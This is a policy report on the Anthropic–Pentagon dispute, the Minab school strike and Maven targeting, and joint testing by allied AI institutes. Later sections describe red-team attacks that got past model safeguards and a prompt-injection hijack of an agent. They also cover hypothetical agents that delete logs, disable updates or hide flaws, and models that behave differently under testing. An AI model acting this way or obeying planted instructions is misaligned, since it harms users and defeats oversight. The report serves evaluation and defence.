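Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). A week later, Leon Panetta, a former defense secretary and CIA director, joined others in urging the court to do so, Law360 reported in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. The court does not appear to have answered by early December. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to take the case because the full court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. But three cases are a small sample, and full courts rarely rehear cases.

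For now, Anthropic is not subject to Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings, the section 3252 designation, or Trump's order to the agencies that had acted on it. The exclusion under section 4713 still stands, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and stop contractors from hiring Anthropic as a subcontractor on Pentagon work. A week after Lin's ruling, Michael announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", as the Washington Examiner reported in *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). This was true because of the section 4713 designation, although Lin had struck down the one under section 3252.

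Contractors have more freedom than Hegseth's post suggested. Government lawyers told Lin's court that companies could use Claude for customers other than the Pentagon. The lawyers said companies could even use it under a general licence to write software for a military system, unless the Pentagon separately told them not to, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Those statements were about the section 3252 designation, so a cautious contractor might still want the Pentagon to confirm that the surviving designation works the same way.

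The California ruling may not be final either. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal. If appeals courts on opposite sides of the country disagree about free speech in contract disputes, the Supreme Court would have a reason to take up the question.

### The eight companies that agreed

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. SpaceX had already taken over xAI, so Anthropic was the only one of the four companies from 2025 left out. The eight agreed to provide AI on the Pentagon's classified networks "for lawful operational use".

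That phrase does not rule out additional limits. OpenAI had announced a classified deal within hours of the government's break with Anthropic. It said the Pentagon would not use its models for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons or to make high-stakes automated decisions. In the contract language OpenAI published, the limit on weapons applies only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, although the limits as announced sound stricter than Anthropic's.

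Directive 3000.09 lets senior officials approve weapons like Thistle, the imaginary drone that hunts missile launchers without an operator's approval. OpenAI's clause would therefore probably allow Thistle to run on its model, but Anthropic's terms would not.

OpenAI also relied on technical controls. It said it would run its models only in the cloud, keep its own safeguards in place and involve employees with security clearances. This gives it a better chance than Anthropic had of noticing a breach. In an internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei dismissed the safeguards as "safety theater". He was writing about a rival that had just taken his company's place, and outsiders can't inspect the classified system to check whether he was right.

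Google has published less about its contract limits. In February 2025 it removed from its AI principles a pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms. It has not released its classified contract with the Pentagon. According to press reports in April 2026, the contract says that Google's AI is not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. It reportedly also gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions. If so, Google would struggle to enforce these stated intentions.

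Some employees of OpenAI and Google preferred Anthropic's approach and, in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting it at the D.C. Circuit.

### Who should decide what is allowed

Trump and Hegseth argued that decisions about war belong to elected leaders. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Voters can replace a president but not the head of a technology company. There is also a practical concern, because if five suppliers had different lists of forbidden uses, a commander would have to know which model each program used before giving an order.

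Anthropic's best reply is that the government keeps control by deciding what to buy. Its lawyer told the D.C. Circuit that the government could choose not to buy Claude if it did not meet the government's needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Similarly, a manufacturer that sells the Army lorries but won't fit them with machine guns does not control the Army. This argument is persuasive when there are other suppliers, and by May the Pentagon had eight. It is less persuasive in the middle of a war, when forces already depend on one model and can't quickly replace it. Trump tried to address that danger in June with NSPM-11's vendor clause.

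Anthropic had separate reasons for its two limits. On surveillance, Amodei argued that AI makes things possible that "existing law was not written to address". Two civil liberties groups supported him in a brief about the enormous datasets that the Pentagon and other agencies collect (ACLU and CDT, 2026). If an agency lawfully bought location records for a million phones, a team of analysts could follow a few dozen people, but a model could go through all the records overnight and list everyone who had attended a protest and then visited a particular mosque. Every step might be lawful, in which case a contract that allowed all lawful uses would not protect those people.

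The Pentagon's supporters can answer that Congress should close gaps in the law, because a contract with Anthropic restricts only Claude and the agency could run the same search on another company's model. That is a good argument for legislation, but it does not mean Anthropic had to help with the search before Congress acted.

Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill people without human supervision. A developer sees its model fail in thousands of situations that no single customer encounters, so the Pentagon should take such a warning seriously. But the developer knows much less about the finished weapon. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no way to measure how it would perform with a particular drone's cameras in fog. The military's testers are better placed to measure that.

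A limit based on reliability should also change as the model improves. Anthropic and the Pentagon could have agreed to keep Claude out of autonomous weapons until a complete weapon had passed trials whose design and results Anthropic could review. Anthropic would have had to agree to drop its limit if the results were good enough, and the Pentagon would have had to show Anthropic evidence that it normally keeps secret. That compromise would not have worked for surveillance, where a more capable model makes the problem worse.

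### CAISI's absence

The American safety institute, then called CAISI, appears to have had no part in the dispute. Under the Pentagon's rules for section 3252, its own officials make the assessments and recommendations, and they do not have to consult the Commerce Department, which houses the institute. In early March several Commerce offices removed Anthropic's products from their systems, even though the institute had agreed to test the company's models.

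The Pentagon eventually based its case in California on the fear that Anthropic would deliver a secretly altered model. CAISI could have helped estimate how likely testers are to catch such a change, for example by having specialists plant hidden behaviour in copies of a model and asking a separate team to find it. Whatever the result, this would have been more useful than a four-page memo by the official who was negotiating the contract. If the team found the behaviour in 19 copies out of 20, the Pentagon would have had less reason to exclude Anthropic, and if it found it in only two, the Pentagon would have had reason to worry about all its suppliers.

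The institute could not have settled the main disagreement by testing Claude, because the disagreement was about whether a company should be able to refuse a lawful use of its model.

### The Banks–Gillibrand bill

In October 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, which would give the Pentagon much more information about its AI suppliers. Vincent reports that it would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to some other conditions. The 2025 contracts had $200 million ceilings, but a company's actual sales might stay below $100 million for years. The Pentagon would have to specify whether the threshold refers to a contract's ceiling or to actual sales.

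The defense secretary would have 180 days to write the detailed rules. Companies would have to disclose their security practices, who can access their model weights, and any suspected sabotage or theft. They would also have to report cases in which a model had evaded its safeguards or taken unprompted autonomous action. At least every 90 days, they would certify that this information was still accurate and complete.

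| What happens | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| Normal business | Certify its information at least every 90 days |
| National security incident, such as theft of model weights | Report within 72 hours of discovery |
| Material vulnerability or worrying model behaviour | Report within seven days of finding that it is material |

Larch's developer would have 72 hours to tell the Pentagon after discovering that someone had stolen the model's weights. If Larch began evading its safeguards, the developer would have seven days from when it concluded that the problem was material. This would leave more room to delay, because a company worried about its contract might take a long time to reach that conclusion.

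Banks wants the Pentagon to have the "visibility it needs to stop insider threats", while Gillibrand worries that it is deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails". The reporting rules serve Banks's aim more directly. The Pentagon would learn whether a supplier is secure, but neither the supplier nor the public would learn what the Pentagon does with the model. The rules also would not settle whether a company can insist on limits like Anthropic's. Because companies would report to the Pentagon, the civilian institute would learn about a dangerous flaw only if someone passed the report on.

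The bill is not law, and neither chamber appears to have voted on it by early December. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless lawmakers pass it or attach its provisions to another bill, most obviously the annual defence act.

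## The Minab school strike and oversight after an attack

On 28 February 2026, the day after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. American forces planned strikes with Palantir's Maven Smart System, targeting software that reportedly still used Claude. That morning, missiles hit a girls' primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The Pentagon has not released the findings of its investigation.

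### From sensor data to a proposed target

Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to find objects in drone video. It now combines many kinds of intelligence in one program. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that American officials said they used Maven in Iran to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them.

In simplified form, Maven takes in data from satellites, drones and other sources and marks sites that may matter. Intelligence officers check those sites against what they already know and decide which are military targets. Maven helps rank the targets and match them with weapons, planners put together a strike, and a commander approves it. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that planners do much of this by clicking and dragging, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes. The New York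 Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* reports that Claude does not create targets directly but works with Maven to pick out points of interest for intelligence officers.

People therefore make at least two decisions before a strike, one when an officer accepts a site as a target and another when a commander approves the strike. But the second decision does little to check the first if the officer and the commander rely on the same old file.

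*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, so ten teams sharing the checking equally would each have had about 14 minutes per target. Steven Feldstein, a former American official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that such short reviews make mistakes inevitable. He may be right about the war as a whole, but planners had probably prepared much of the first day's list in advance, so haste is a weaker explanation for Minab than for later strikes.

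Poor object recognition by Maven is also a doubtful explanation for the strike. Air Force Times reported that Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024 put Maven's accuracy at roughly 60%, against 84% for human analysts, and below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. Those figures are old, and they measure whether software can tell what an object is, whereas the planners at Minab needed to know what a building was used for.

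### What is established about the strike

Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian deaths, counts at least 157 people killed and 95 wounded in the strike. O'Connor gives 156 dead, including 120 children, while Iranian officials have said more than 175 died.

The evidence that the missiles were American is strong. An American official told NPR that a preliminary military assessment found the United States at fault (Michigan Public, 2026). In May Admiral Brad Cooper, who directs the war as head of Central Command, told a House committee that the attack "correlated" with an American strike. Trump has been less consistent. He said in June that "mistakes are made", but on 24 June he also said "I don't think it was us".

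In September a United Nations fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission's report, quoted in *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes* (Lotz, 2026), said that American forces had failed to "do everything feasible to verify that it was a military objective". Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, an article on the campaigning site Antiwar.com, says that the United States "intentionally targeted" the school. But in the passages he quotes, the mission concluded that American forces aimed at the building and were reckless about what it was, not that they knew it was a school. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. American officials never answered the mission's requests for information.

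### What unnamed officials have alleged

Most of what the public knows about the cause comes from anonymous officials, several of whom told reporters that the intelligence was out of date. Those preparing the target appear to have believed that the site was a Revolutionary Guard naval base. Cooper testified that the school stood on an active cruise missile base. But *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that the school's archived website shows it next to a Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. Software for comparing old and new images existed, but Semafor could not establish whether anyone had asked for such a comparison.

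According to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder, an intelligence analyst had noted changes at the site years earlier, but the note never reached the planners because the relevant systems did not share data. Separately, three sources told CNN that senior officers had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

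Both could be true, but they call for different remedies. Better software might have delivered the analyst's note to the planners. But if senior officers had already been warned about old files and went ahead anyway, another warning from better software probably would not have stopped them.

AI's role is the most disputed question. O'Connor cites media reports in which American officials blamed over-reliance on AI, along with the old intelligence and the ignored warnings. Semafor's sources blamed people instead. Investigators examined whether AI models or data programs had caused the mistake, and officials told The New York Times that this was unlikely. House Democrats asked in March whether Maven had picked the school, and the Pentagon has not publicly answered.

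Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The company has an interest in saying so, but its denial is compatible with most of the officials' accounts. A program that displays a ten-year-old record as an analyst entered it has worked as designed, but Palantir's denial does not address whether the design should have included a warning about the record's age. Larry Lewis, who has advised the Pentagon on civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for features that protect civilians, "so they don't get them".

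Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, according to The Next Web. He plausibly did not know, because Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts. According to some early press reports, Claude suggested about a thousand targets on the first day. Those reports are hard to reconcile with the officials' description of a model that points out sites for people to examine. Nobody has published evidence that Claude proposed the school.

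Biden's 2024 framework was still formally in force on the day of the strike. If Maven counted as a high-impact use, the Pentagon should have taken the required precautions or recorded a waiver, but the public does not know which it did.

### Who could investigate or correct the failure

Five bodies had some power to find out what happened or prevent another such strike.

| Body | What it can do | Main limit |
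|---|---|---|
| Central Command | Investigate, change procedures, restrict how staff use Maven | It is judging its own operation |
| Pentagon inspector general | Obtain records and publish findings | It can recommend changes but not order them |
| Director of Operational Test and Evaluation | Oversee realistic trials and report to Congress | It does not decide whether commanders use a system |
| Civilian-harm staff | Establish how civilians died and spread the lessons | Superiors can keep a case from them |
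| Congress | Summon witnesses, withhold money, pass laws | The minority party cannot compel answers alone |

Central Command has done the most to investigate the strike, but in private. Within a week, an initial inquiry had concluded that American forces were probably responsible. By mid-March there was a formal investigation that was supposed to interview everyone from planners to the people who fired the missiles, and Central Command received the findings in April. An official quoted by Egypt Independent explained the later delay by saying that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes that needed more examination. In July the Pentagon was still calling the investigation "ongoing", but CNN reported that month that the Pentagon had delayed an intelligence review connected with the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence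 review into Iran school strike*. The time needed to trace an old error through several agencies doesn't explain why the Pentagon could not publish an interim account of what it had established by April.

The DoD Inspector General (2026) examined the Pentagon's programme for reducing civilian harm, not the Minab strike. In 2022 the Pentagon had adopted a plan with 133 actions, including a central database of incidents and a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. The report found that by February 2025 the Pentagon had mostly completed seven of the plan's 11 objectives. That month two senior officials proposed major changes. Hegseth had not announced a decision by April 2026, but the Pentagon had already stopped funding the database and holding the steering committee's meetings, and had lost or reassigned many of the staff.

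The inspector general warned that the Pentagon might no longer be complying with a policy that federal law requires, and recommended a plan to fix this. The under secretary for policy disagreed that he needed one, and the recommendation remained unresolved. The head of the inspector general's office lost his job in the upheaval after Trump returned to office, and finding a successor took nearly a year, Just Security reported. In May 2026 the office also opened an evaluation of how Southern Command, which covers Latin America, selects and attacks targets. A similar evaluation of Central Command could trace a target file like Minab's from the analyst who wrote it to the officer who approved the strike.

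The operational test office should have been able to say before the war whether Maven's users noticed when data was out of date. In a May 2025 memo, Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive, and the 2027 budget request proposed another large cut. The office does not appear to have published any assessment of Maven's part in the strike. Its duties regarding Maven are unclear, because Directive 3000.09 may not cover targeting software.

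The Civilian Protection Center shrank from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, according to *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026). The center was developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments of civilian harm, but two defence officials told Turse that its remaining staff could not investigate major incidents such as Minab. The assistant will not help much with incidents that staff aren't allowed to investigate.

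The cuts also affected what commanders could know. On the day the inspector general's report came out, the commander of the war said he had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. The Intercept (2026) pointed out that the abandoned database could have helped.

The full programme would have improved the school's odds of being spared, though it is hard to say by how much. Current and former officials told Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, that the programme's policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian deaths over the past year. The programme called for mapping where civilians were before an attack, which is what went wrong at Minab. But the misleading file seems to have survived from 2019 or earlier, so the programme had not caught it even in 2023 or 2024, when the programme was growing.

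Senior officers had advised Hegseth to keep the programme, according to Rose and Allam (2026, *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program*). By the end of August, the Pentagon was considering partially restoring it after its own top officers objected, according to Bowman and Fadel (2026, *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program*).

In Congress, most of the pressure has come from Democrats. In July more than two dozen senators, led by Kirsten Gillibrand, gave the administration a week to disclose the findings and asked for a plan to prevent a repeat. Senator Elizabeth Warren and nine other lawmakers complained the same month that the Pentagon could no longer meet its legal duties on civilian harm. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, had already told the Army's leader, "You are in violation of the law right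 now," according to Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*. None of this led the administration to disclose the findings. A committee majority could subpoena them, and the Republicans' defeats in November's midterms may change which party controls some committees in January.

### What an AI safety institute could have examined

No AI safety institute had a mandate to examine Maven before or after the strike. CAISI's agreement with Anthropic did not cover software that another company had built around Claude for the armed forces. The British institute had no authority to examine an American military system.

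If the Pentagon had invited an institute to test Maven in 2025, evaluators could have taken 200 real sites whose use had changed, such as barracks that had become clinics, and loaded only the old files into a copy of the system. If Maven had then proposed 180 of them as targets without warning about the age of the information, the Pentagon would have known about the weakness before the war. The evaluators could then have entered a correction, like the analyst's note about Minab, in a connected database and checked whether it reached the person planning the strike.

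Claude would have needed a different test, closer to what the institutes already do. Evaluators could give Claude an old file that lists a site as a naval base, along with a recent web page from a school at the same address, and count how often its summary mentions the contradiction. A model that mentioned it 95 times out of 100 might have been the best safeguard in the system, but one that left it out would have made the outdated file more convincing.

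The officers who approve targets need testing too. An institute could adapt its uplift studies by giving two groups of officers the same proposed targets and showing only one group when each site was last verified. If the group that saw the dates rejected far more of the outdated targets, adding the date to the screen would be an easy improvement. If both groups approved nearly everything, the Pentagon would have to give officers more time or fewer targets.

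The most useful evidence about the strike would be Maven's records, if they exist. Investigators could check which files Maven displayed for the Minab site, whether anyone used Claude to summarise them, and how long the reviewing officer looked at the result. That could answer the question Amodei could not. They would need access to some of the Pentagon's most closely guarded data, and probably staff with targeting experience, which civilian institutes mostly lack.

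An institute's report would also have gone to the same senior officers who, if CNN's sources are right, had already dismissed warnings about old intelligence. Protecting the school required the authority to block any target that nobody had recently rechecked, and only the Pentagon's chain of command had that authority.

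## Joint testing and warnings among allied institutes and cyber agencies

The British institute had no authority to examine Maven, but it has tested several commercial models together with its American counterpart. Both belong to a network of ten institutes and government offices that compare their testing methods. The cyber agencies of five English-speaking countries cooperate separately, through a much older intelligence alliance. In May 2026 they together advised organisations on using AI agents safely.

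### From safety institutes to measurement science

The American institute founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. The network first met in San Francisco on 20 November, the same day NIST announced the TRAINS taskforce. Its members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

In December 2025 the international network of AI safety institutes met in San Diego and dropped "safety" from its name, as Britain and the United States had already done with their own institutes. It is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), and Britain coordinates it, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its members aim to agree on how to measure what advanced models can do.

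Members have different reasons for taking part. Narayan, the British AI minister, talked about public trust. In NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the American government said it took part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Kenya and France can agree with the Americans on how to score a test without sharing that purpose, which may help explain why the Network's work has stayed so technical.

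In February 2026 the Network published a list of agreed practices and open questions, shortly before a summit in India where members planned to continue their talks. They met again in Seoul in July, alongside a machine-learning conference, and completed their first guidance document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which is meant for outside evaluators. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), it covers how to choose a benchmark, keep settings comparable and bring out a model's full ability. Members plan to work on agents next.

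### Three exercises in comparing results

The Network has run three joint exercises. Members cared more about whether their methods agreed than about how the models did.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Two unnamed models for leaks and fraud, two for hacking |
| Languages | English, plus one test in 14 languages | Ten | Nine for leaks and fraud |
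| Tasks | School maths, reading comprehension, multilingual questions | Privacy, crime, intellectual property, attacks on safeguards, hacking | Data leaks, fraud, hacking |
| Leaders | United States, Britain, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, Britain | Singapore, Britain |

In the 2024 exercise, three institutes gave Llama the same maths questions and got different scores. The American institute scored it at 96.4%, the British at 94.8% and the Singaporean at 89.9%. The teams then read each other's code and the model's full answers, and found that they had set different limits on answer length and used different methods to extract the final number. After they removed those differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

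Debugging could not remove the difference between the British and American scores on the reading test, because it came from how each team instructed the model and not from a mistake. The British team gave the model basic instructions, and it scored 73.3. The American team told it to reason step by step and spent longer refining the instructions, and it scored 82.7. The British score is closer to what a casual user would see, and the American score is closer to what a determined user could get.

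If governments had agreed to restrict any model that scored above 80 on a test of dangerous knowledge, a gap like this would have led the Americans to restrict the model and the British to leave it alone.

For the 2025 language exercise, members translated more than 6,000 prompts, many of them requests for help with crimes or attempts to get round a model's safeguards. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reported that safeguards usually worked slightly less well in other languages than in English, but every language stayed within roughly 10–15% of the English results. Safeguards were weakest against attempts to get round them.

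Native speakers noticed problems that a single score doesn't show. In Malay, Telugu and several other languages, a model sometimes began with a warning and then gave some of the harmful instructions. In Japanese and French, it tended to avoid a blunt refusal, so a grader had to decide whether a polite evasion counted as a refusal. A second AI model did the initial grading, and Vij and colleagues concluded that people still had to check its grades. Most languages had only a few human graders, and the published results came from a single run.

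The hacking part of that exercise used a public benchmark and one that France had developed internally. Members agreed on their instructions to the model beforehand, so they had much less to reconcile than in 2024, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

By July 2025 the joint tests focused on agents, which use tools and take several steps on their own. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of task. In the first, the user openly asked for something harmful, such as another person's chat history. In the second, the request was innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained hidden instructions to steal data or money. In the third, the request was innocent but easy to handle badly, such as posting a batch of tweets, one of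 which contained a password.

The agents did much worse than the chat models had. In English they passed about 40% of the tasks. The best result in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other, while the highest pass rates in the language exercise had reached about 99%, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. The two exercises used different models and tasks, so their results aren't directly comparable. An agent could also fail without doing anything dangerous, by refusing an innocent request or being unable to use its tools. A government that wanted to know how many of these agents would leak a password would need to count those failures separately.

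AI graders disagreed with human graders on 23% to 28% of the agents' results, usually by being too lenient. This is a serious problem for international testing because no institute has enough people to read every step of thousands of long tasks in nine languages. Singapore and South Korea have continued with a smaller joint test of whether agents leak data during ordinary work, with no attacker involved (Singapore AISI and Korea AISI, 2026).

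Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office ran the hacking tests for the July exercise (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). They found that doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, produced almost no extra successes. But in 2026 UK AISI reported that raising such limits does change how capable recent models appear, according to summaries in its *Updates on AISI's work*. It also found cheating in all its evaluations of cyber ability. Institutes therefore need to agree on how much computing to allow and what counts as cheating before they can compare their scores.

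The United States contributed to the analysis in February 2025 but did not participate in July. None of the exercises tested whether a model could help someone make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon.

### The American and British tests of Claude

Countries have mostly worked in pairs to test for those dangers together. In April 2024 the American and British institutes agreed to test models jointly, share research and access to models, and exchange staff. Britain has also made agreements with France, Canada and, in 2026, Australia and Germany. The Australian agreement covers best practice and research findings, a more modest promise than access to unreleased models.

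US AISI and UK AISI ran the first joint test under the American agreement on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, before its release on 22 October 2024. Their *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes "separate but complementary" tests in four areas.

| Area | American test | British test |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Below human experts on most research questions; sometimes above them when given specialist software | Not published |
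| Hacking | 32.5% of 40 public challenges, against 35% for the best earlier model | 36% of "apprentice" tasks, against 29% for the best earlier model |
| Software and AI development | Average improvement of 57% on a scale set by human results, against 48% | 66% of software tasks, against 64% |
| Safeguards | Public attacks got round them in most cases | Public and private attacks got round them routinely |

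The American and British institutes seem to disagree about whether the new Claude was better at hacking than its rivals, but the gap in the American tests was a single challenge, 13 solved instead of 14. The British institute used 47 challenges, 32 of which it had developed privately, and reported results at one level of difficulty. Either result alone could mislead a reader about Claude's progress, since the American one might suggest none and the British one a lot.

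In the biology tests, the model did better with specialist software, which a real user could also have. Testing the model alone would have missed this. Britain chose not to publish its biology findings, so outsiders can't tell whether it saw the same improvement.

Both institutes got past the safeguards they tested and gave their findings to Anthropic before it released the model, but neither reported that the company changed anything as a result. Anthropic may have made changes privately or relied on other protections, such as monitoring its users. The public report came out on 19 November, four weeks after the model's release.

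The US and UK AI safety institutes tested OpenAI's o1 together before its release in December 2024. They examined its abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development (US AISI and UK AISI (2024)).

### What OpenAI changed

The evidence of changes is much better for 2025, when the American and British institutes worked separately with OpenAI. The company described the results in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

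CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites on a person's behalf. Its testers found two security flaws that at first looked useless to an attacker because other protections blocked them. When the testers combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent, the attack worked in about half of their attempts. An attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on any website where the user was logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

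UK AISI attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse from May to August. OpenAI gave the institute's testers unreleased prototypes, versions of models with some refusals removed, and the private reasoning of the models that monitor users. It also switched off the system that would normally ban them. The testers sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, the company changed its product settings, retrained some of its filters and fixed mistakes in how it enforced its rules. The testers then attacked the safeguards again.

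By the end, UK AISI could still get past all the defences, but only with sophisticated techniques that set off many warnings. An ordinary attacker who set off that many would probably have lost their account before succeeding. OpenAI has an interest in presenting the work as a success, but it admitted specific weaknesses and reported UK AISI's own view that the safeguards had become substantially stronger.

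The contrast with Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggests that how long testers work with a developer matters more than how many governments take part. A joint test just before a release gives the developer little time to fix anything. But each government kept its own relationship with OpenAI, so the British did not automatically learn from an American fix, and the other eight members of the Network did not automatically benefit from it.

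### A Chinese model under test

In July 2026 the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Moonshot had launched it on 16 July and planned to let anyone download it by 27 July, according to the institutes' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Officials had reportedly told CAISI a month earlier to pause its public reports, but NIST posted this one.

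The evaluators gave Kimi K3 initial access to a simulated company network that was deliberately vulnerable and undefended, and asked it to complete a 32-step attack. It succeeded in one of ten attempts, TechInformed reported. In a separate set of 41 tasks, leading American models achieved full exploits in 20 and Kimi K3 in none, according to The Decoder. The institutes concluded that the model could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" if someone gave it initial access.

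One success in ten attempts is weak evidence about the true success rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. But Moonshot later released the model for download, and an attacker with a copy can keep trying. If the rate is 10% and attempts are independent, 20 attempts would give an 88% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9²⁰). A hospital's old computers might well resemble the test network.

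China appears in this work mainly through its companies' models. It is not a member of the Network, and no Chinese body appears among the participants in the three exercises. Australia ran the Mandarin tests in the language exercise. However, the UK government said in its institute's 2023 founding paper that the institute would share results with other countries where advanced models would be deployed, if it could do so safely and appropriately, and that wording could include China. If testers in London found a way to make Kimi K3 much more dangerous, they would have a practical reason to tell Moonshot, because it would be the company best placed to change the next version.

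### The advice of six cyber agencies

Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States share intelligence through the Five Eyes alliance, and their cyber agencies regularly issue joint advice. On 1 May 2026, six of these agencies published guidance on AI agents. Five are signals-intelligence agencies or parts of one, including the NSA and Britain's NCSC. The sixth is CISA, America's civilian cyber agency.

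The cyber agencies' joint warnings cover the danger to organisations that use AI agents, not the danger that someone will use an agent to design a weapon. The Australian Signals Directorate's joint text, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), tells organisations never to give an agent "broad or unrestricted access", especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and recommends agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks".

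The agencies explain the risks with hypothetical cases. In one, a company lets an agent approve purchases and gives it access to the company's finances, email and contracts. An attacker breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses, and can then change contracts and approve payments under the agent's name. The records look normal because they attribute every action to a trusted agent. In another, someone asks an agent to install a security update and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes evidence that investigators would later need, because nobody had limited what it could delete or who could ask it to.

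An agent can also cause harm without an attacker. If its job is to keep a server running, it may turn off security updates to avoid restarting the machine. The agencies warn that agents may behave differently during testing and may hide flaws they discover.

Most of the remedies come from ordinary computer security. An organisation should give each agent as little access as possible, replace its passwords often, watch everything it does and keep it away from its own logs. A person should approve any action where a mistake would be serious, and people should decide which actions those are rather than leaving that to the agent. CISA (2026) also emphasised regular security assessments when it announced the guidance.

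The agencies wrote that small changes in wording can alter the results of existing tests, and that gaps in testing methods make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. The Network had learned much the same from its own exercises. Until methods improve, the agencies want organisations to prioritise the ability to contain and reverse mistakes over efficiency.

This advice fits military use badly. The agencies acknowledged that agents already support "mission-critical capabilities" in defence, which are not low-risk tasks. Five weeks later Trump signed NSPM-11, which emphasises fast adoption. The NSA helped write the guidance, but as agency advice it does not override the president's instructions.

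An army could still use the guidance as a checklist. If Larch, the hypothetical targeting model, could edit target files as well as read them, an enemy might send a radio message that Larch was bound to intercept, with a hidden instruction to mark a missile site as a school. An army that followed the agencies' advice would let Larch propose the change but not make it, and would keep the original entry.

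### What governments can share

Governments find it easiest to share methods. UK AISI and Singapore have each published their testing software, and the Network can exchange public benchmarks and translated prompts freely. For the 2024 exercise and the language tests, the Network used models that anyone could download, so no government had to ask a company for permission.

Dangerous test material, such as questions and answers about making a nerve agent, is harder to share. Canada's institute has argued for openness about a test's purpose and methods, but would withhold datasets on weapons and hacking, as well as details of successful attacks on safeguards. Withholding the datasets also keeps the test questions out of future training data.

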